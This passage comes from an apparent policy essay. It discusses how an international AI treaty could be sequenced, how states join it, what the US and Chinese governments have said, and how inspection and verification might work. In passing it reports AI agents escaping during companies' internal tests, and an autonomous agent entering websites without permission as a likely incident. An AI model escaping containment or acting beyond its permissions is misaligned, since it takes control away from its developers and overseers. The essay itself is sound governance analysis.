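He is right about the time, since the chemical treaty took 17 years from the start of serious work to entry into force. Supporters of an AI treaty sometimes reply that governments can commit to negotiating before they know the details. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the pandemic treaty as an example. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in 2021 that they urgently needed one. They adopted it in May 2025, but left its most disputed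 part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex they had yet to negotiate.

Existing law can be used faster than a treaty can be agreed. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). But the government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a proper regulator because they think laws written for other purposes are an unstable basis for controlling AI.

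European law has a different gap. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be billions for the largest companies. But the Act mostly does not cover internal research models or testing before a model goes on the market, according to a summary of Huijts in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*. It may therefore not cover agents that escape during a company's own tests, and such escapes are a large part of what alarmed the leaders who signed the Call. Laws against hacking may not fill the gap, because they generally require someone to have broken in on purpose, which is hard to prove against a company whose software did it unexpectedly.

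So enforcement would achieve less than Spielkamp hopes, at least until legislators extend the laws. It also stops at the border. The EU and the United States could prosecute every offence under their laws without learning anything about a training run in China, and Chinese officials would have no more reason to believe that American rules applied to the Pentagon's suppliers. A treaty is supposed to give each side that assurance about the other.

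But governments should not wait for the treaty before enforcing the law. Any treaty would have to work through national regulators with the power to enter a data centre and demand its records. A country that builds up such a regulator now will have something to offer in negotiations, its companies will already be used to inspection, and it will still have the regulator if the negotiations fail.

The orders of events that governments have tried, or proposed, compare as follows.

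| Order of events | Example | Argument for it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control first, then disarmament | Baruch's plan, 1946 | Nobody disarms before they can check the others | Never adopted; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Prohibition first, then control | Gromyko's plan, 1946 | The leader gives up its advantage at once | Never adopted |
| Body first, obligations later | IAEA, 1957 | Inspectors are ready when states want them | Comprehensive safeguards after about 14 years |
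| Obligation first, verification later | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | States can agree quickly on a ban | In force since 1975, with no inspectorate; the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Obligation and body in one treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Inspectors' powers fit the rule | In force since 1997; parties destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria hid some of its weapons |
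| Joint trials, then a treaty, then a network built before entry into force | Test-ban treaty, 1996 | Experts can make progress while governments disagree | The network works; the treaty is still not in force, so there are no on-site inspections |

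## Adding states and duties in stages

Governments can build a treaty in stages. They can begin with a few states and admit others later, which political scientists call widening, or begin with light duties and add heavier ones, which they call deepening. Nuclear safeguards grew in both ways over several decades. With AI, widening might mean India or the United States joining the 32 states behind the Norway–Finland Call, and deepening might mean adding a limit on training to an earlier duty to report incidents.

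Adding states and adding duties can conflict. A government willing to report incidents may refuse to admit inspectors, so negotiators who insist on including every state from the start may have to settle for the duties that the least willing state will accept.

### Starting with the keenest states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that negotiators can avoid much of this by starting with the states that want deep cooperation and admitting others as they come to want it too.

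Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates the argument with eleven states that pollute the same water, numbered from the one that wants the strictest pollution limit to the one that wants the loosest. The treaty's members choose a single limit for everyone by simple majority, so they settle on the one the middle member prefers. That is state 6's preferred limit if all eleven are members, but state 3's if the treaty admits only the five strictest.

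The early level can also survive the admission of some new members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assume that changing it takes a two-thirds vote. Suppose the five founders have settled on state 3's level and then admit states 6, 7 and 8, whose views haven't changed. Five of the eight members would now prefer a looser rule, but they need six votes, which they get only when state 9 joins.

There is some evidence for this from trade. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization, found that both increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as more joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. The decline might have other causes. For example, tariffs had already fallen a long way by the time many of the later members joined, so there was less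 left to cut.

Gilligan uses GATT as evidence for the opposite view. Its founders invited a wide range of states in 1947, and India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, soon joined. Apparently no one worried that India would hold back the other members. The two readings don't quite contradict each other, since the problem may have arisen even though the founders didn't worry about it.

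His main objection, a theoretical one, is that the trade-off appears only because the treaty sets the same level for everyone. If each state can have its own limit, a reluctant state can join on easy terms without loosening the others' limits. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, they cut their combined pollution from 4 to about 1.5, which brings the five-state total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins, it has to cut only from 2 to 1.34, but the other four now get something in return for cutting further and come down to about 0.8 between them. The total falls to about 2.2, so the broader treaty is also deeper.

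Europe's agreements on acid rain fit this quite well. A 1985 protocol required every party to cut its sulphur emissions by 30%, and Britain, one of the largest emitters, stayed out. In 1994 governments agreed on a new protocol with a separate target for each country, and Britain joined. But British power stations were by then switching from coal to gas for other reasons, which made the cuts much cheaper than they would have been in 1985.

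The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which Gilligan also cites, is a less encouraging example. It set different limits for different countries and none for developing ones. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also binding developing countries. Gilligan's model assumes that states care about their own gains and not about whether a rival gains more. The United States and China would care about little besides which of them gained more. An AI treaty could probably give Kenya and Germany different duties, but it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a looser limit for Chinese laboratories than for its own, or Beijing accepting the reverse.

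### When the keen states have little to restrain

In both models, each member's restraint benefits the others, so five strict states do make the water cleaner. But most governments that want an AI treaty have few or no frontier developers to restrain, so even a very deep treaty among them would barely reduce the risk.

Pollution from different sources also adds up, whereas some AI dangers may depend on the single most reckless developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns in a forum post that one careless project outside a treaty could cancel out the restraint of everyone inside it. That warning is about superintelligence escaping human control. The comparison with pollution holds up better for harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, because each developer that behaves better probably reduces the total.

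But middle powers do control some important parts of the AI supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the market for the memory those chips use. If the Netherlands had to report where the lithography machines go, or the United Arab Emirates had to admit inspectors to its data centres, that state would take on a burden and the others would learn something they couldn't easily find out. So the advice to start with the keenest states might still work for AI if the founders chose duties they would actually be able to break.

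### A game of joining

A small game shows why the order of joining matters so much. All its numbers are invented.

In a simple model, ten equal states are considering a treaty to restrain frontier AI. A member gains 2 for each other member whose restraint has been verified by inspectors. It loses 5 from disclosing information and giving up profits, and 1 more for each state that stays out, because outsiders may overtake it and must be monitored. A state that stays out gets 0. If k other states have already joined, joining is worth 2k − 5 − (9 − k) = 3k − 14.

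The first state to join would get −14. A state that joins with four others already in gets −2, and with five others in it gets 1. If all ten are in, each gets 13, so every state would like the treaty to exist but none wants to join early. Negotiators can solve this with an entry-into-force condition under which the treaty binds nobody until six states have ratified it. The first state to ratify then risks nothing while it waits, and every member gets at least 1 once the treaty takes effect.

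Now suppose two of the ten are leading states, and a member loses 5 instead of 1 for each of them that stays outside.

| Who is in | What the treaty requires | What each middle power gets |
|---|---|---|
| All eight middle powers, neither leading state | Restraint | 14 − 5 − 10 = −1 |
| All eight middle powers, one leading state | Restraint | 16 − 5 − 5 = 6 |
| Four middle powers, both leading states | Restraint | 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 |
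| All eight middle powers, neither leading state | Testing and reporting only | 14 − 2 = 12 |

With both leading states outside the treaty, the middle powers lose by restraining themselves, even if all eight do so. The old condition of six ratifications would now be unsafe, because six middle powers could bring into force a treaty that all of them regretted. They need a condition that prevents the treaty from taking effect until at least one leading state has joined.

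The test-ban treaty did this by naming 44 states, any of which can block it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was less strict. It needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. When it took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82%, according to figures Gilligan cites. An AI treaty could count shares of the world's AI computing in the same way, but the United States probably has well over half of it, so a two-thirds rule would in effect require US ratification.

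In the last row, the duty is only to test models and report the results. Each member loses 2 by doing this, and loses nothing more when others stay outside. Each middle power then gets 12 without either leading state. That figure is generous, since another country's test reports are counted as worth as much as its restraint. But a middle power would still gain 0.1 if each other member's reports were worth only 0.3.

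The game's most doubtful assumption is that outsiders get nothing. If members' restraint makes the whole world safer, a state can benefit without joining. The example with ten equal states and a condition of six ratifications changes if each outsider gets 2 for every member. The sixth state still ratifies, since otherwise there is no treaty and it gets 0. But the seventh would get 4 by joining and 12 by staying out, so membership stops at six and every government tries to be one of the four outsiders.

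Gilligan avoids this problem by assuming that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty and the talks continue. He admits this is a limitation, and in his own example the fifth state would be better off if the others went ahead without it. Negotiators could copy his assumption by requiring all ten states to ratify. That would end the free-riding but give each state a veto.

In the game, the leading states also lose the same amount from restraint as everyone else. If a leading state lost 20, its net payoff from joining would be −2 even after all nine others had joined, so no order of joining would bring it in. Someone would have to reduce its loss or make staying out worse.

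### Who should begin

Chesterman and Hall would start with middle powers. They accept that the United States and China will be indispensable in the long run, but don't think that at the beginning the two "should be permitted to hold the entire process hostage". They also see the main conflict as between governments and private companies, a conflict every government faces, rather than between the United States and China.

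The best argument for this is that shared tests and incident reports are useful whether or not the leading states join. Middle powers would also write the first draft. In a version of Gilligan's model with five identical states, the state that makes the proposal only has to cut its pollution to 49% of the usual level, while the others cut theirs to 25%. Middle powers can't count on a similar advantage, because a leading state that joins late can demand a new draft.

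The best argument against having middle powers go first is the −1 payoff in the game. If they move beyond testing and reporting on their own, they take on real burdens and leave most of the danger in place. MIRI adds that members must monitor the states outside, and that each member's share of this work is largest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members. This would be especially hard for small countries with small intelligence services, yet a coalition of middle powers would have to ask those countries to go first.

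Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They think if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two stopped together and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore need other states to join fairly soon, and Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to do so. MIRI hopes the large founders would also pay for most of the early monitoring, so that smaller states could join later at much lower cost. Starting with two governments also makes rules faster to revise than starting with fifty.

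In the game, both leading states and any four middle powers are enough to make restraint worthwhile. But neither leading state is offering to join, so a plan that needs both at the start may never begin.

The two leading states would also struggle to run such a regime alone. MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members because they control crucial parts of the chip supply chain. The leading states therefore have a reason to involve some middle powers early, and those middle powers have a reason to seek a role before they are invited.

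The two sides disagree largely because they have different duties in mind. Chesterman and Hall want shared tests and incident reports, which middle powers can usefully begin alone. Scher and colleagues want a ban on large training runs, which would achieve little if middle powers began it alone. Both plans could proceed at once, with middle powers building a testing system while Washington and Beijing discuss training runs separately. The two sides would still disagree about whether the testing system would ever lead to a ban or would only make governments feel that they had dealt with the problem.

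### A possible sequence for AI

In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together researchers from China and the West, proposed their own rough sequence of steps. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) begins with national authorities that register models, report incidents and agree on tripwires, or warning signs that call for a response. Developers of more capable models would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that their system is safe, for independent experts to check. Later, states might verify each other's declarations of large training runs, if researchers can find ways to do so.

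A fuller sequence might have five steps.

| Duty | What a state discloses | Who must take part | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What went wrong, what harm followed and how the developer responded | Any state where people use AI, though reports from states with frontier developers are worth most | Journalists and intelligence agencies rarely find a serious incident that a government failed to report |
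| Shared tests | Test methods, and the results for particular models | States with good evaluators, and developers who give them access | Separate teams get the same result on the same model, and some models come close to an agreed danger level |
| Declarations of large training runs | The size, place, date and general purpose of each run | Both leading states, and any state that hosts very large data centres | Declarations match chip sales, power use and satellite pictures, but governments still can't tell what the chips were doing |
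| Monitored runs | Records from chips and sensors, and some access to sites | The same states, and those that make chips or chip-making machines | Monitors catch staged violations, raise few false alarms and leak nothing, and tests suggest that larger models would be dangerous |
| Limits on training | All of this, and enough to show that there is no secret project | Both leading states, and nearly every other state with large clusters | For relaxing the limit, years of evidence that developers' safeguards work |

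The last column mixes evidence that the current duty works with evidence that the danger justifies a heavier duty. A government could reasonably ask for both, but they may not arrive together. Monitoring could work perfectly while the models looked harmless, and few governments would then see a reason to go further. Or evaluators could get a frightening result years before anybody could verify compliance with a limit.

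Declaring a run gives rivals useful information, so neither leading state is likely to declare its runs alone. This is the first step that both have to take together. However, they could exchange declarations privately before other governments have finished the earlier steps, such as agreeing on test methods.

Evidence of danger would come mostly from the shared tests, and experts disagree about what a test can prove. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes their positions. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a beginner make a weapon. He would work backwards from results that would convince policymakers, such as those of a randomised trial of whether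 non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence that their models are safe.

This choice largely determines how quickly states would take on further duties. Under Righetti's approach, they would add none until someone produced a convincingly bad test result. The other approach would require a developer to stop until it could produce a convincingly good one, which might take a long time because the tests are so immature. Leading states would almost certainly prefer to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to move to the next stage.

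Taking the easy steps first may also be the wrong order. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) ranks the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it. It counts a state's refusal to accept verification as reversible, the wide spread of chips as difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. While governments wait for the politics to improve, they therefore lose forms of control that are much harder to recover than a state's consent.

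States should therefore probably start tracking new chips early, although chip tracking sounds like part of a much more demanding regime. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold, since only a few factories make the advanced ones. A register of new chips would show much about who was buying which chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a model. It could begin with the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and China could add its own production later.

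States also have to move through the whole sequence fairly quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their limit of 16 H100 chips for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years. If states took two years over each step from incident reports to limits, they would reach limits after eight years, and the computation needed would by then have fallen by a factor of about 6,600. It may fall even faster, since Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

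### Two other ways to divide the steps

Scher and colleagues add six stages to their draft treaty. They call the sequence hypothetical and say they aren't recommending it, although MIRI refers to "our recommended rollout phases" in its forum post. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The two countries also start tracking chips. In the second, each gives the other a confidential annual account of its most consequential AI systems and the location of its data centres, and announces major training runs in advance. In the third, they negotiate limits and try out ways of verifying how chips are used. The full treaty takes effect in the fourth. The fifth stage is for learning how to build superintelligence safely, and the sixth is for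 building it.

This plan always puts the two leading states first, and other countries copy the forms those two have worked out. It moves declarations ahead of shared tests, which makes sense if only two states are involved and neither trusts the other's evaluators. But it has no dates and no criteria for deciding when one stage has gone well enough to start the next. It also leaves the hardest changes to a single step between the third and fourth stages, when states would go from trials to restrictions on research, monitored facilities for nearly all AI chips and a ban on large training runs.

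The five-step sequence splits that jump in two by adding a period when monitors watch large training runs that are still legal. A government could get used to inspectors before it had to give up any models. Scher and colleagues, though, see those legal runs as the danger. Barnett, who helped write their draft, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so once a dangerous one existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Anyone who expects such a model within a few years will see the period of monitored runs as a delay at the worst time.

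In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to undergo audits of their models, security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would accept that power when they ratified the treaty, so using it would not require a second ratification.

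The conditional treaty would require governments to agree only once, which is an advantage over five separate negotiations. If each of the five steps in the table had an 80% chance of being agreed once the one before it was in place (another invented figure), the chance of reaching limits would be only about 33%. But under the conditional treaty, a leading state would have to accept at the outset that a network made up largely of foreign officials could halt its companies' work. It would probably ask for a veto over any pause. If it got one, governments would have to negotiate again each time the institutes found something alarming, which the treaty was meant to avoid.

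The states would also have to agree on a threshold, and there is little agreement so far. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the first one anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. Some use several thresholds, so the duties increase with the size of the model instead of over time. Tolga Bilge, for example, would have a joint international laboratory develop models above 10^23 operations and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25. States would then not have to decide when to move to the next stage, but they would have to accept the final stage immediately.

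### When the first step is the last

The usual worry about starting with something easy is that governments will stop there. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best example. Much of the public pressure for it came from fear of radioactive fallout, most of which faded once the signatories moved their tests underground. The treaty committed them to seek an end to all nuclear tests, but negotiators took another 33 years to produce a treaty that would ban them, and the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

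The 1963 treaty stopped most of the fallout, and because the two sides had failed to agree on a full ban, the alternative was probably no treaty at all. Nobody can know whether public fear would have forced a full ban a few years later if the treaty had not eased it. But incident reporting could similarly ease fear of AI. If governments handled escapes and cyberattacks in an orderly way, the public might well become less alarmed even if the models were becoming more dangerous.

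Acid rain is the encouraging case, because a light first step produced evidence for the next one. The convention that European and North American governments signed in 1979 required little more than cooperation on research and monitoring. The monitoring network showed how much sulphur each country was sending to its neighbours. West Germany, powerful and at first reluctant, changed sides in 1982 after its scientists reported widespread damage to German forests. Its change of position helped bring about the protocol with the 30% cut three years later.

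Governments could go ahead without Britain's consent in 1985 because the new duties were in a separate protocol that each state could accept or refuse. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been unable to do this because they work by consensus. An AI treaty that started with reporting should let willing members add heavier duties through separate protocols. Otherwise a state could join at the easy stage and use its vote to block later ones. Separate protocols would help with tests and reports, but much less with limits, because the members that refused would probably be the ones whose participation mattered.

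The founders could also agree in advance what would trigger the next decision. IDAIS proposes early-warning thresholds, set below the point at which a model becomes unacceptable. A treaty could require its members to vote on the next duty within, say, six months of two national institutes separately finding that a model had crossed such a threshold. Members might still vote no, but a government that wanted to do nothing would have to say so in public, soon after the evidence appeared, instead of letting the subject drop.

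The Montreal Protocol went further for smaller changes. Its parties can vote to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the vote binds all of them without a new ratification. In 1987 they planned to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to stop producing them by 1996. Members of an AI treaty could use the same method to lower the size of training run that a state has to declare. Leading states would find this easier to accept for declarations than for limits, since a lower declaration threshold would give their companies more paperwork without stopping them from training any models.

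## Why the states that would be bound object, and what terms might answer them

Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly explained why it did not join the Norway–Finland Call, so their objections have to be inferred from what their leaders say about international control of AI in general. American officials have said a good deal about this, and Chinese officials much less.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

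In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, when Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

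Trump himself talks more about winning. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. He said the United States led China by a year or more, perhaps two, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

In Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that people had to watch (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*; SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI). But that same week Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two remarks are compatible if he meant national rules that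 the two countries happen to share, but he hasn't said so.

At home, the Trump administration has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it gives China no assurance about American companies, though auditors with experience of checking those companies might later be useful to a treaty.

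In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its seat. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's published outline covered sharing technology, aligning rules and helping developing countries, but not inspecting data centres.

Xi's own statements are brief. On 19 November he said China and the United States should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). None of this conflicts with the Norway–Finland Call, which asks states only to explore an institution. China may simply prefer an organisation it designed and would host, but that is a guess.

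These statements hardly mention military secrets or cheating, the two subjects that dominate academic writing on verification. Scholars infer objections on those grounds from earlier arms control. Another inference concerns relations between the United States and China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, who helped to create the UN's AI panel as an adviser to Kenya's mission, calls persuading Washington to put its weight behind the UN "an extremely uphill task". Negotiators could spend years designing inspections that protect secrets and then find that the Americans object to the inspecting body, or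 to sharing anything at all.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that trade mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

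At the September talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit on a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

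Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Even for a telephone line, both governments would first need laws requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they pass it on. He also thinks the channel will last only if each side protects the sensitive information it receives.

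The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included it, and nobody could verify it as Bessent described it, because "involved" would cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

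The presidents reached an oral understanding about AI in November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, a definition of an incident or a working channel, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the channel. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* reports that Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover risk management, model testing and human oversight. A joint testing exercise would fit that agenda if both sides wanted one.

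Meanwhile the dispute over chips got worse. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Inspection would give away secrets

The secrecy objection rests on the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe: inspectors who get close enough to catch a forbidden training run will also learn things that help a rival.

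The usual answer is managed access, in which the inspected state limits what inspectors see but must still try to satisfy them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a challenge inspection may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers and let inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings or rooms to inspect. If it denies them access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve their suspicion another way.

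Inspecting a random sample can reveal a lot about compliance while exposing little else. Suppose a data hall has 1,000 racks of chips, and 50 of them are secretly being used for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 60 racks picked at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50, though they see only 6% of the racks.

This invented example makes AI inspection look easier than it would be. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in a plant for weeks, but an operator can move or stop a computing job before inspectors get inside. Inspectors would need records that the operator could not alter afterwards, such as the cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose.

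Small disclosures also add up. If the inspectors return each month and pick another 60 racks at random, they will have seen about half the hall within a year. Daley wants designers to measure this leakage, including what a rival could learn by combining many small answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured it for six narrow verification tasks, though not for a whole monitoring system.

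The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but limited inspections on its own territory. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate had already insisted that samples collected in the United States must not go to laboratories abroad. The Senate would probably want similar clauses in an AI treaty, and China would have strong reason to copy them. Both governments could then let inspectors visit commercial data centres but keep them out of military ones.

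That might still be worth having if most frontier training takes place in commercial data centres, as it seems to now. But managed access limits what visitors see at a known site, so it does not help when a state wants to keep the site's existence secret.

### Restraint would give away a lead

Trump objects that the United States is ahead, so any restraint hurts it more than it hurts China. Whether that is true depends on the kind of restraint.

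Take the low end of his estimate, a lead of one year. If both countries stop training larger models on the same day, the Americans stay about a year ahead for as long as the halt lasts. If a treaty instead caps models at a level that neither country has reached, American companies get there first and wait, and a year later the Chinese companies arrive and the lead is gone. The leader should therefore prefer a simultaneous halt and the follower a cap. (The halt would not freeze the gap exactly, because both sides would go on improving their algorithms.)

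The two countries would avoid this choice under the reciprocal warning arrangement Daley considers, in which they declare large training runs but do not limit them.

Governments have done something similar with missiles. Since 1988, an agreement has required the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned date and the areas of launch and impact. The agreement does not limit the number of launches. When Russia suspended its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice. China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009, and in 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific.

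These notices reveal little because the other side's satellites would detect the launch within minutes. Announcing a training run reveals more, because the run might otherwise stay secret for months.

Daley sets out three conditions under which giving warning might be worthwhile. Both sides must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency response to a surprise must exceed the benefit of concealment. Suppose that lasting dominance is worth 100 to the leading state, and that keeping its training runs secret raises the chance of achieving that dominance by p. Suppose secrecy also brings a 50% chance of a panicked reaction that would leave the leader worse off by 20. Giving warning then avoids an expected loss of 10 but gives up an expected gain of 100p, so the leader should accept only if p is below 10%.

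The numbers are made up, but they suggest that it takes little confidence in a decisive lead to make a state reject the bargain. American officials also claim that the lead itself is a safety measure, which reciprocal warning does not answer. Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On that view, a treaty would have to protect Americans better than the lead does. If the fear is of Chinese models that criminals already have, a rule about future training would not help much.

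### A rival would cheat

Governments can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme to argue that a ban would restrain only honest states. The premise is that a rival could gain a serious advantage before being caught, or would face few consequences afterwards.

Daley's answer to the first part is monitoring during training, with quick challenges. For the second, the parties would agree on penalties in advance, from closer inspection up to suspending access to each other's markets. But they would first have to agree on how likely inspectors must be to catch a cheat. The nuclear test ban talks broke down over this point in early 1963.

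By then, the American and Soviet governments had accepted in principle that a ban on all nuclear tests would need some inspections on their territory. Seismographs picked up many underground explosions, but analysts could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and President Kennedy wanted seven.

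In 1961 the Americans had asked for 12 to 20 visits, depending on how many tremors went unexplained. They later lowered the number, partly because research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes than expected would look suspicious. The remaining gap, between the three visits the Soviets would accept and the seven the Americans wanted, was political. Khrushchev believed that American officials had told his diplomats about three would be enough, which the Americans denied. He complained to an American visitor that he had talked his colleagues into accepting three and Washington had then asked for more. Kennedy faced senators who thought even seven was too few.

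Suppose the Soviet Union had secretly carried out five tests in a year, hidden among a larger number of unexplained tremors. If inspectors chose tremors at random, their chances of visiting the site of at least one test would be as follows.

| Unexplained tremors in the year, including the five tests | Visits | Chance of reaching at least one test site |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 20% |
| 70 | 7 | 42% |
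| 20 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 7 | 92% |

The numbers of tremors and tests are invented. Real inspectors would have had better chances because they would have gone to the most suspicious places. But a seismologist could at most have filled in the last column. Whether a 20% chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union depended on what it stood to gain from five secret tests and what it would lose if they were exposed. An American president also had to consider the harm to the United States if inspectors missed the tests. So two well-informed people could read the same table and disagree about whether three visits were enough.

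In this example, better seismographs help more than extra visits. If they reduce the unexplained tremors from 70 to 20, three visits do better than seven did before. The two governments could have tied the number of visits to the number of unexplained tremors, as the American proposal of 1961 did, but they would still have had to agree on the ratio.

Daley notes that they disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty as well as the number of inspections. The Americans might have learned less from seven inspections with tight limits on where inspectors could go than from three with loose limits.

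In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set the problem aside. Within two weeks they had finished a treaty that left underground nuclear tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments.

Negotiators on AI could likewise leave out the hard part, which is what companies train and use internally. They might agree only on rules for new chip factories, very large data centres and the public release of models, which outsiders can mostly observe. The gap would be large, since some of the incidents that prompted the Norway–Finland Call involved models that companies were still testing.

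If they included training, they would face several versions of the question about three and seven. Daley lists some of them: how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to find, with what probability and how soon, and how to count a run spread over several sites. Opponents could ask for a little more certainty each time, and he warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Governments could make this tactic harder to use by agreeing on acceptable error rates before anyone builds the monitoring system.

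None of this guarantees that governments will respond when monitors catch a state breaking the agreement. If China broke it and the United States closed its market, American companies and consumers would suffer too, and China knows it. An agreed list of penalties makes inaction more embarrassing for a government but doesn't prevent it.

### An international body would be biased or slow

Kratsios objects to the kind of body that would be in charge. A leading state might trust the inspections but not an organisation in which dozens of governments with no frontier companies could outvote it. It might also expect the organisation to take two years over something urgent. Arms-control inspectors have used much the same procedures for decades, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI at six to 24 months.

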